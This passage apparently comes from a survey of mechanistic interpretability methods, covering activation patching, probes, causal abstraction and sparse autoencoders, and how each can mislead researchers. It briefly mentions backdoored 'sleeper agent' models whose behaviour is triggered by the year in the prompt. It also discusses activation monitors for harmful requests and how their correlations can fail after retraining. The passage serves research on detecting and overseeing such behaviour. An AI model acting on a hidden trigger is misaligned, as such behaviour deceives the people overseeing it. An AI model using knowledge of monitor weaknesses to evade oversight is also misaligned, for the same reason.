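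Results also depend on where a component comes in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If either one's contribution is removed, the model no longer predicts "Prize". But restoring the neuron alone is enough to recover the prediction, because its saved value already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Researchers can trace the route between components with path patching, in which the copied activation affects only one chosen later component.

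### Components that compensate

In real networks, some components take over when others stop working. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, can add "Mary" to a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". It does this partly with attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When researchers disabled one of these heads, a backup head began to do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another study in which such backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6.

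This makes tests of necessity misleading, since a small drop could suggest that the head hardly mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the remaining 30 per cent is usually large enough to notice. Researchers can also remove the backups along with the head, or test whether restoring the head is sufficient.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) found a similar gap between sufficiency and necessity. Blicharz and Grunwald studied which internal numbers in BERT, a text model, distinguish AI-written text from human writing. For each of six AI models, they used 7,500 texts, half by the model and half by people, and recorded 9,216 numbers per text, 768 from each of BERT's 12 layers. They used one probe to select between 53 and 92 useful numbers, and a second to classify the texts using all 9,216. They then changed the selected numbers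 and measured the effect on the second probe.

| Change to the selected numbers | Result | Result for random sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| AI values copied into human texts | 1.07 to 8.15% reclassified as AI | 0.08 to 0.79% |
| Human values copied into AI texts | 0.65 to 5.74% reclassified as human | 7 to 12 times lower |
| Average values used for every text | Accuracy down 0.03 to 0.11 points for five AI models and 1.06 for the sixth | Accuracy down 0 to 0.06 points |

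Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is easy to inject but hard to erase, because thousands of other numbers carry much of the same information. But injection was easy only in comparison with random sets of numbers, and even in the best case the patch left more than 90 per cent of the human texts classified as human. The experiment also tests the probe rather than BERT, because they edited the probe's input after BERT had finished running. Changing a number from layer 3 therefore could not affect layer 4, and the results don't show whether BERT's later layers depend on the selected numbers.

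### Patching a direction and matching an algorithm

If French is a direction, copying a whole component is too crude, because everything else in the activation comes with it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for patching along one direction. In the French example, it is

**h**′ = **h**ₑ + (p_f − pₑ) **v**,

where **h**ₑ is the activation from the English run, **v** is a vector of length 1, and p_f and pₑ are the projections of the French and English activations onto **v**. The patch gives the English activation the French projection and leaves everything at right angles to **v** unchanged. If the projections are 2 and 0, as they were on average in the earlier worked example, the researcher adds 2**v**.

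Researchers often don't know which direction to patch. In Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction, the problem is to match the network to a simple algorithm. An algorithm for the prompts about opposites could have one variable for the language and another for the idea to express, and output the word for that idea in that language. The network implements this algorithm if each variable corresponds to a part of the network's activations, so that replacing that part has the same result as changing the variable.

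Suppose the algorithm takes the language from "Le contraire de chaud est" and the idea from "The opposite of big is". It then outputs "petit". If the researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network, the network should also output "petit". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activation to swap. It rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them between two runs and rotates the result back, and then the network finishes its computation. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the output agrees with the algorithm as often as possible. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes an early success with a network that reported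 whether two pairs of objects both matched or both differed. The network followed a simple algorithm exactly, but its variables were spread over several neurons, so patching individual neurons would have missed them.

### States that the network never produces

Some researchers remove a component by setting its activation to zero. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and the output may change only because the later layers have never received such an input. Replacing the activation with its average over many texts is slightly better, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, but can cause the same problem. They recommend copying activations from a similar prompt, which tends to keep the network closer to its normal states. Even then, the patched run combines parts of two runs in a way that may never occur naturally.

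Makelov and colleagues describe a network small enough to check this by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The output always equals x and comes entirely from the third number. The first number has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher copies the third number from a run with input 5. The hidden numbers become (1, 0, 5) and the output becomes 5, so the researcher correctly concludes that the third number is the one that carries the signal. Yet no input produces (1, 0, 5), because the first and third numbers are always equal in a normal run. A state that no input produces is a reason for caution, but the conclusion drawn from it can still be correct.

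### The subspace illusion

In the same network, a patch can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Suppose the researcher patches along (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the first two hidden numbers. The projection onto this direction is 1/√2 for input 1 and 5/√2 for input 5, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5.

The result suggests that this direction carries information from the input to the output, but in a normal run neither of its two numbers affects the output. The patch has an effect because the first number differs between the runs and changing the second changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a new route to the output instead of revealing the one the network uses.

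Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. To complete these, the model has to track whether the repeated name comes first or second. Earlier research had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributed little to this. They used DAS to find one direction in that block's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

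| Part that they patched | Average reduction in logit difference | Output changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

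The logit difference is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one, so a reduction of 100 per cent means the model no longer favours either name on average. Patching one direction in the MLP block had a large effect, although patching the whole block did not. To find out why, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the next set of weights cancels out, like the first number in the small network. The effect then fell by more than two thirds, while the direction in the residual stream kept about 90 per cent of its effect in the same test.

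Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights remove, so even a direction that faithfully carries a feature will usually have an ineffective part. In the small network, the direction of the third number, which carries the signal, also has such a part. They calculate that without it, patching along the direction changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the full effect, so the test would reject the correct direction.

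This calculation depends on how the vector is scaled. Removing part of a vector makes it shorter. Wu and colleagues patch along the shortened vector, whereas Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a vector of length 1. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes. But the misleading direction passes too, because in this network what remains of both directions points along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the correct one keeps. The test therefore fails in this example with either scaling, as Wu and colleagues claim. It may work better in GPT-2, where the MLP block has 768 outputs instead of one.

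Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result weak. The direction in the MLP block changed the answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right, so they conclude that DAS found no relevant structure there. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the logit difference is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

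The result for the whole block is good evidence that GPT-2 does not normally use the block to pass on the order of the names. The alternative is that two routes through the block usually cancel each other out, which Makelov and colleagues think is unlikely to be common. A researcher can influence the answer through the direction in the block, and Wu and colleagues may be right that this is a real fact about the network. But it is not enough to show that the network has a feature for name order there.

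### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS searches only for directions, but causal abstraction doesn't require variables to be stored along directions, and exceptions such as the circle for the days of the week suggest that some aren't. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under five assumptions, if the rotation can be replaced with any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task.

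The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must give different inputs different activations and, for each possible output, have at least one activation that leads to it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order and must perform the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, a complicated enough function can recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can produce an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The network will then appear to implement the algorithm, whatever it normally computes. Powerful probes have a similar problem, since they may learn a task that the network never performs.

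Sutter and colleagues found that such functions could also be trained. On the task of comparing two pairs, they reached over 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy in a network with random weights. They then matched an algorithm for sentences like the one about Mary and John almost perfectly to randomly initialised language models of several sizes. They also matched it, less accurately, to two small trained models that had never learned the task. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network implements an algorithm.

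One response is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. In a model with 410 million weights, the accuracy of these maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, which we would expect if they captured something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason to prefer linear maps, and these maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Researchers who search only for directions would also miss any variable that the network stores in another way.

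Testing the map on new kinds of input is another safeguard. The theorem guarantees that a matching function exists but not that anyone can learn one that works beyond the training data. Sutter and colleagues tested a learned function on sentences with names absent from its training data, and its accuracy was low. For French, the researcher could train the map on some pairs of opposites and test it on others, or on prompts about something else.

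These safeguards may still leave more than one candidate. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that several different features can each appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to identify the true cause. They add that many interventions affect several behaviours at once or work on some inputs but not on similar ones. For example, a patch meant to change only the language might turn "small" into "petit" but "cold" into "chaud", which is French for "hot". A researcher who checked only that the output was French would miss the change in meaning.

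## Whether a feature that can be read must also be used

Probing and patching can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same state. For example, removing one of the French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in a large model raised the model's prediction error on French by just 0.2 per cent. On the philosophical account, this small effect does not matter, because anyone who records the neuron's activity can detect French.

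Critics accept that the reading is reliable but deny that it reveals a feature of the network. They argue that if the later layers never use the neuron's activity, it is only a trace of the input. A forester can similarly learn about a drought from a narrow tree ring, though the tree does nothing with this record. These critics think it is a mistake to call the neuron a feature, because the word suggests that the neuron helps to explain what the network does.

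### Use as a condition of representation

The critics' argument comes from philosophical work on representation. Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts them. The first is that the pattern must carry information about the property, and this is the only condition a probe tests. The network must also use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

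The condition about misrepresentation separates a network's errors from an instrument's errors. Suppose an English essay on Paris puts a model into its French state, and the model continues the essay in French. The model has mistakenly treated an English text as French. Now suppose the essay instead activates a neuron that no later layer uses. A researcher who relies on this neuron to detect French will get a false alarm, but the network has made no error. We could just as well say that the neuron correctly detects texts about France. How later layers use a state is therefore part of the reason for saying that it represents the French language and not something correlated with it.

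Patching can deliberately create a mismatch between a network's internal state and the text it is processing. If a researcher copies the internal state from a French run into an English run and the model continues in French, that is evidence that the network uses the state and that the state can misrepresent the text.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe features as the relevant variables in a model's computation, which seems to exclude a variable that the computation never uses. But their definition of a faithful explanation requires its intermediate activations to match the model's at each layer. Taken literally, this means an explanation that left out an unused neuron would be slightly less faithful, even though the neuron doesn't affect the output.

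Neuroscientists have had much the same dispute. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) criticised what they called the decoder's dictum, the idea that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. A classifier can use any statistical difference in the recordings, including differences that the rest of the brain doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these representations predict how people categorise the object.

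Requiring use is difficult partly because a network may use a state only for some tasks. The year in the prompt changed the sleeper agents' behaviour only on coding questions. A researcher who tested only other questions would find that changing the year had no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the network never used it. Backup components can also make a state that is used appear unused. A claim of use should therefore specify the behaviour and the inputs. Showing that a network never uses a state is much harder than showing that a probe can read it, because the first claim covers every input.

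Requiring that the network use a feature seems right for anyone who wants to explain or control what the network does, but it is less important for someone who only wants to know when a property is present.

### Monitoring with a correlate

A monitor can work well by reading a correlate, as long as the correlation holds wherever the monitor runs. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, propose a monitor that flags harmful requests by reading a prompt's activations before the model starts its answer. Such a monitor could be useful even if the model used other activations to decide whether to refuse.

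But a feature that correlates with the input may not predict the output well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, gave several models written directions for a walk and asked whether it ended where it began. In Emu3, a model trained on images and text, a probe could tell whether the walk ended ahead of or behind the starting point with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet Emu3 itself answered only 12 to 18 per cent of the questions correctly.

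Zhang and colleagues infer that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. Other explanations are possible. Guessing yes or no should give about 50 per cent, so some of the failures may be due to the form of the answers. The probe also did best on the model's earliest layer, which suggests that the probe may have worked out the endpoint from the words in the directions instead of reading a result the model had computed.

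Whether a network uses a feature also matters if the network changes. Suppose a company monitors a state that correlates with some behaviour but plays no part in producing it. If the company trains the model further to change the behaviour, the behaviour can change without the state changing, and the correlation may no longer hold. The company would need to test the monitor again after each round of training. It also could not prevent the behaviour by editing the state.

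### Removing what a probe reads

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue a large amount of information in networks' activations. Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced amnesic probing to find out how much of this information mattered. They removed the information that a probe had identified, let the network finish its computation and measured how its behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy did not necessarily reflect how important the information was for the task.

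The simplest way to remove a direction is

**h**′ = **h** − (**w** · **h**) **w**,

where **h** is the activation and **w** is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. After this step every activation has a projection of 0 onto **w**, so the probe gives the same reading for every text.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, note that later work added two requirements, that the removal be complete and that it be selective. To see why completeness matters, suppose that French text adds 2 to each of two numbers in the activation, and that each number also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. If a probe uses only the first number, removing its direction leaves the second untouched, and a new probe on that number would still be right 84 per cent of the time. An unchanged output would then be very weak evidence that the network doesn't use the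 feature, because it could be using the second number. Researchers can train a new probe after each removal and remove its direction too, until no probe beats the baseline.

Removing one feature selectively is difficult when features overlap. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, an English text about a dog has the activation (−½, √3/2). Removing the French direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, √3/2), which lowers the reading for dog from 1 to 0.75. If the output changes, the damage to the dog feature might be the cause. Researchers usually compare the effect with that of removing random directions, but this only partly solves the problem, since a random direction may not overlap with the dog feature in the same way.

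### Readable variables in strings of brackets

Removal tests are easiest to interpret when the researchers know what the network should compute. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets. The depth at each character is the number of brackets still open after it, so the depths in ([{}]) are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. To choose the right closing bracket, a model needs to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The models had two layers, each with one attention head, and got at least 98 per cent of closing brackets right even when the matching bracket was ten or more positions back.

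A probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the directions the probe had identified did not reduce accuracy on four harder versions of the task. Sharma and colleagues also tested distance, meaning how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs. Removing eight dimensions associated with distance lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, whereas removing eight random dimensions lowered it by 48.5. But when they stopped the second layer's attention head from attending to the matching open bracket, accuracy on the harder versions fell by 96.7 points. Blocking a random connection lowered it by only 1.4.

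Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance are decodable but not causally necessary. The evidence that the models need attention to the matching bracket is very strong, but the evidence that they don't use depth or distance is much weaker.

The probes used the output of the last block, after which the network only has to convert the activation into scores for the next token. Removing a direction at that point can't reveal whether an earlier attention head used it. The strings also had a maximum depth, at which the next bracket was always a closing one, so depth would help a model predict when no more brackets could open. But the accuracy measure covered only the choice of closing bracket, which doesn't require depth.

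The removal method also seems to miss variables that the network uses. A probe on the residual stream identified the most recent open bracket with 100 per cent accuracy, and the task depends on this variable, but removing the probe's direction had a much smaller effect than blocking the attention connection. The fact that removing the depth direction had no effect is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use depth.

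Sharma and colleagues report a further test that suggests the model uses these variables. An attention head's focus is determined by comparing vectors called queries and keys. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from these vectors, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell from nearly 1 by between 0.78 and 0.89. They infer that the attention head probably uses the geometry that the probes detect. This result needs a comparison with random directions, since removing those from the residual stream was also very damaging, but it makes it hard to describe the variables as unused.

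The right layer can be just as hard to find in larger models. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a language model represents its user's expertise. A probe read this best at layer 8, but changing the model's state there had no effect on the output. Making the same change after the middle of the network produced most of the expected effect, which began near layer 36. The paper concludes that the model stores the information early and uses it late. The layers in between may instead compensate for the early change, since they can still compute the user's expertise from the rest of the conversation. The study covers one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not apply elsewhere.

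### Which parts of a truth probe matter

Tiwari and colleagues tested a probe that reads whether a factual statement is true. They gave Gemma 2 9B statements along with an instruction to answer incorrectly, and the model replied "True" or "False". The probe used a direction in layer 20 that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents to split this direction into parts, and ranked the latents in two ways. The first ranking used |**w** · **d**ᵢ|, which measures how closely the latent's direction **d**ᵢ aligns with the probe's direction **w**. The second used gradients to estimate how strongly each latent affected the difference between the scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 latents in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would have given fewer than one.

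Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27 per cent. Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent of answers, and removing random latents changed 1 per cent. The 27 per cent figure is near the top of the range. In a check with five samples of the data and 23 shared latents, the averages for the three groups were 10.5, 5.9 and 1.0 per cent, respectively. The model still gave a valid answer every time.

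Despite the paper's title, the network does use the direction that the probe reads, since removing the whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers. The result is about how to find the latents responsible. A latent contributes fᵢ(**w** · **d**ᵢ) to the probe's reading, where fᵢ is its strength, so one that aligns closely with the probe contributes little if it is seldom active. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also trained a mask to find the latents that contributed most to the reading. The table compares groups of 16 latents.

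| How they chose the latents | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents that contributed most to the probe's reading also changed the most answers. Reading and use therefore matched fairly well once the researchers accounted for the latents' activity.

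What the latents represent is less clear. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The removal did not make the model honest, and the latents may represent something closer to a tendency to answer "True" than to the truth of the statement.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

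The state that registers a concept in the input may differ from the one that makes the model write about it. Nalagatla and colleagues studied this in four language models, using only the sign of each number in an activation. For each of about 175 concepts, such as animals and emotions, they took 50 tokens and found the numbers whose signs best distinguished these tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. They could then detect the concept by counting how many of the signs matched, with an average AUROC of at least 0.995.

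To find which numbers matter for writing about a concept, the researchers looked at the weights that turn the final activation into scores for the next token, and worked out which signs would raise the scores of the concept's words. The rankings of numbers for reading and writing were almost uncorrelated (0.01 to 0.11). When the researchers added the writing pattern inside attention blocks in the middle of the network, the models produced fluent text that included the chosen concept 60 to 77 per cent of the time. One model continued "Yesterday I went to the" with a supermarket when the concept was food and a hospital when it was emotion.

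In another experiment, Nalagatla and colleagues found that the reading numbers do play a part in what the model writes. Flipping the signs of these numbers lowered the scores of the concept's words by an average of 5 to 22, depending on the model. Flipping random numbers, or those belonging to a different concept, had no such effect. Pushing the reading numbers further towards the concept did nothing, which they attribute to the numbers already having the right signs.

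The network therefore seems to use both sets of numbers, but in different ways. The difference resembles that between a state for "this text is in French" and one for "the next word should be French". A researcher who tried to steer with the reading numbers and failed would be wrong to conclude that the network did not use them.

A model can also respond to a state that an instrument fails to read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. It tested whether the answer could be read with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an intermediate activation. Function vectors could steer a model even when the logit lens could not read the answer. The failure may be a limitation of the logit lens, and a probe trained on the same activations might do better.

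### Different properties and the wrong direction

Zhang and colleagues found what looks like a very clear difference between where a feature can be read and where it is used in Chameleon-7B, another model trained on images and text. A probe distinguished questions about walks from logic questions with 100 per cent accuracy at all 32 layers. They also calculated a direction that separates text from images and removed it at one layer at a time. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the walks from 42.0 to 14.4 per cent and slightly improved accuracy on the logic questions. Removing it at layers 6 and 7 also had large effects, but removing it at layers 0 to 4 lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, and removing it at layer 20 had no effect.

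However, the probe and the removal tested different things. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the two kinds of question use different words, such as "left" and "forward" in one and "True" and "and" in the other, so a probe could tell them apart without any information about space. A probe that read only the projection onto the removed direction gave less uniform results, reaching 100 per cent at layer 5 but averaging only 68 per cent from layer 16 onwards. These results are closer to the pattern of causal effects, although this probe also did well at several layers where removal had little effect.

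A badly estimated direction can make a network appear not to use a feature that it does use, as happened with a larger version, Chameleon-30B. Zhang and colleagues first calculated the direction from token embeddings or artificial sequences, and removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They then recalculated it by passing real images through the model's image-processing step. Removing this new direction in the middle layers lowered accuracy on the walks from 57.6 to 24.0 per cent, while accuracy on the logic questions barely changed.

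Sometimes no selective test is available. In the part of the BAGEL model that processes images for understanding, a projection could distinguish the two kinds of question with up to 74 per cent accuracy, but removing that direction had no clear selective effect. Removing 16 dimensions lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial questions and 32.3 points on the controls. This experiment can't show whether the spatial information is unused or the model uses it in a form that is mixed with other information.

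### Settling a particular case

To find out whether a network uses a state, a researcher should change the same state that was read, at the same layer and position, and measure a behaviour that ought to depend on it. If the behaviour changes as predicted, and comparable random changes do not have the same effect, that is good evidence that the network uses the state. Replacing the state with its value for another case is more informative than removing it, because it gives a specific prediction. For example, replacing the state for French with the state for Italian should make the network produce Italian words, not just worse French.

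If removing a feature doesn't change the network's behaviour, the researcher must check that the removal worked. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) illustrates this with a truth probe. After an attempt to remove the information at layer 24, new probes could still read it with a score of 0.91 to 1.00. At layer 32 the score fell to about 0.6, close to the 0.58 that shuffled labels gave in a control. But the removal at layer 32 worked only for some numbers of removed dimensions, and the paper draws no causal conclusion from the unchanged behaviour. It would also help to apply the same method to a variable that the network certainly uses, such as the most recent open bracket. If removing that variable has no effect either, the method is not sensitive enough.

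Even completely removing a feature from one layer may have no effect if the rest of the network compensates. Hu and colleagues describe similar compensation in mice. While a mouse prepares to move, neurons are active in both halves of a region called the anterior lateral motor cortex. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move, so each half could evidently restore the other. In a neural network, a researcher can check whether later layers rebuild the missing information, and then remove it from every place where a probe can find it.

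A model that continues French texts in French must use some information about the language, but it is uncertain whether any of that information comes from the French neuron. Removing the neuron raised the model's error by 0.2 per cent, which is weak evidence that the neuron is idle if a new probe can still detect French almost perfectly without it. The researcher could instead remove the information about French from all the neurons that carry it, then restore only this one. If the model's predictions on French improve substantially, and restoring other neurons helps less, the later layers can use this neuron, even if they normally have other sources.

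## Telling a fact about the network from a fault of the instrument

An instrument can report a feature that the network lacks or miss one that it has. A wrong reading looks just like a right one, so researchers need to test the instrument on cases where they already know the answer. They can use a null baseline, such as Chadwick's run without the particle source, to measure how often the instrument reports something that isn't there. They can use a positive control, a case known to contain the feature, to check whether the instrument can detect it at all.

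### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

A network with random weights is a natural null baseline for SAEs because it has learned nothing, so any latents found in it must come from something other than learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this baseline with Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, and trained SAEs on both the original and randomised versions.

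The latents were scored with another language model, which described each one from texts that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were those where the latent was active. In the larger Pythia models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest model. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

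Heap and colleagues also tested a version that gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance. The scoring method can therefore distinguish patterns from noise, but it can't determine whether the network learned a pattern or the pattern was already in the text.

Random weights preserve many of the patterns in a text. Suppose the input to a layer is the sum x₁**d**₁ + x₂**d**₂ + …, where only a few of the strengths x₁, x₂, … are above zero. Multiplying this sum by the weight matrix *W* gives x₁(*W***d**₁) + x₂(*W***d**₂) + …, which has the same strengths along new directions. An SAE might therefore find a latent for "le" and "la" in a network with random weights. This latent would be a decent detector of French text, but it wouldn't be evidence that training had given the network a representation of French.

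Heap and colleagues found that latents in the later layers of the trained models were active on a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random networks stayed tied to one token or a few. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. So they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks. But a high average score proves little. For any particular latent, a researcher can check whether a random version of the network has one that responds to the same thing. I would expect to find a match for a latent that responds to the word "coffee", but not for one that responds to errors in several programming languages.

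### Training the autoencoder again

If an SAE finds the network's own features, a second training run should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7, a fairly lenient threshold that allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

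Only 42 per cent of the roughly 32,000 latents were shared by the two SAEs. In a larger SAE, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had only the second SAE might have concluded that the network had no feature for these abbreviations.

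Agreement between SAEs depends on how researchers train them. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement in SAEs that penalise the strengths of the latents than in those that keep only the k strongest. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matched latents rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right units.

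Ghosh and colleagues also proved that two SAEs will increasingly agree as the data grow if four conditions hold. Both must have the same training objective, their data must be representative of the same activations, training must get close to the best possible solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. The theorem doesn't establish whether real networks meet the last condition, which is the one in dispute.

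Defenders of SAEs reply that the latents that vary between runs matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent's direction reappeared. The average was about 75 per cent, though this is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent for Pythia, because they compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable latents from the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents because those were active less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to fragments of words and punctuation.

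Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different runs lay in much the same subspace. To see how this can happen, consider that some models place the days of the week on a circle, which lies in a plane. Any two perpendicular directions in that plane describe it equally well, so two SAEs could learn different pairs and have no matching latents, even though both had found the plane. This is a good defence of SAEs as a way to find important regions of activation space, but it also means that an individual latent's direction in such a region depends partly on the training run, not just on the network.

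Agreement between SAE training runs doesn't prove that a latent reflects something the network learned. Two SAEs trained on a network with random weights might agree because both picked up the same pattern in the text.

### When several sets of features fit

Researchers also have to choose a method and interpret its results, and different choices can give conflicting sets of features for the same task. Philosophers of science have argued that this problem is most serious when scientists hope to discover something new. People can reject a strange account of how a network recognises dogs, because they know what dogs look like. They have less knowledge to check an account against in cosmology, where two analyses of networks disagreed about whether the peaks or the voids in the distribution of matter were more informative. These philosophers conclude that features found in a network can suggest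 hypotheses but should not count as evidence for them, and that scientists should report the alternatives they considered.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their reply on the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in things like electrons. According to this argument, the success of science would be a miracle if the things its theories describe did not exist. Similarly, if a supposed feature lets researchers predict how a network will behave in many new situations, it would be surprising if the feature were only an artefact of their method.

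This is persuasive when one account predicts much better than its rivals, but it gives no reason to choose between two dictionaries that predict equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether explanations of a network are unique, suggests either looking for stricter criteria based on causal abstraction or stating the practical goal of an explanation. Someone who claims that the network has a single unit for French needs evidence against the alternatives, while someone who only wants to flag French text can use whichever latents work.

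### Measurements that went wrong

Instruments other than SAEs also need checking. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement failures from a research programme on how language models refuse requests and represent moral content. In every case, the faulty measurement gave a plausible number instead of an error. The programme used four models, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, but the evidence for each failure comes from only one or two of them.

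| Apparent result | What was wrong | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A direction has no moral content | Even known moral directions scored below random ones at that position | OLMo |
| One very large number distorts every measurement | It dominated the activations at other positions, not the one that mattered | Llama |
| A direction is no different from random ones | One number held so much of the variance that nearly all the random directions pointed the same way | Qwen, Llama |
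| The parts of the network contribute three times their total | The calculation left out a normalisation step | OLMo |
| Arguments can make the model refuse but not comply | The test of compliance used only requests that the model was already certain to refuse | GPT-OSS |
| One model locks into refusal and another doesn't | The measurement came after the first model had already decided | Llama, OLMo |

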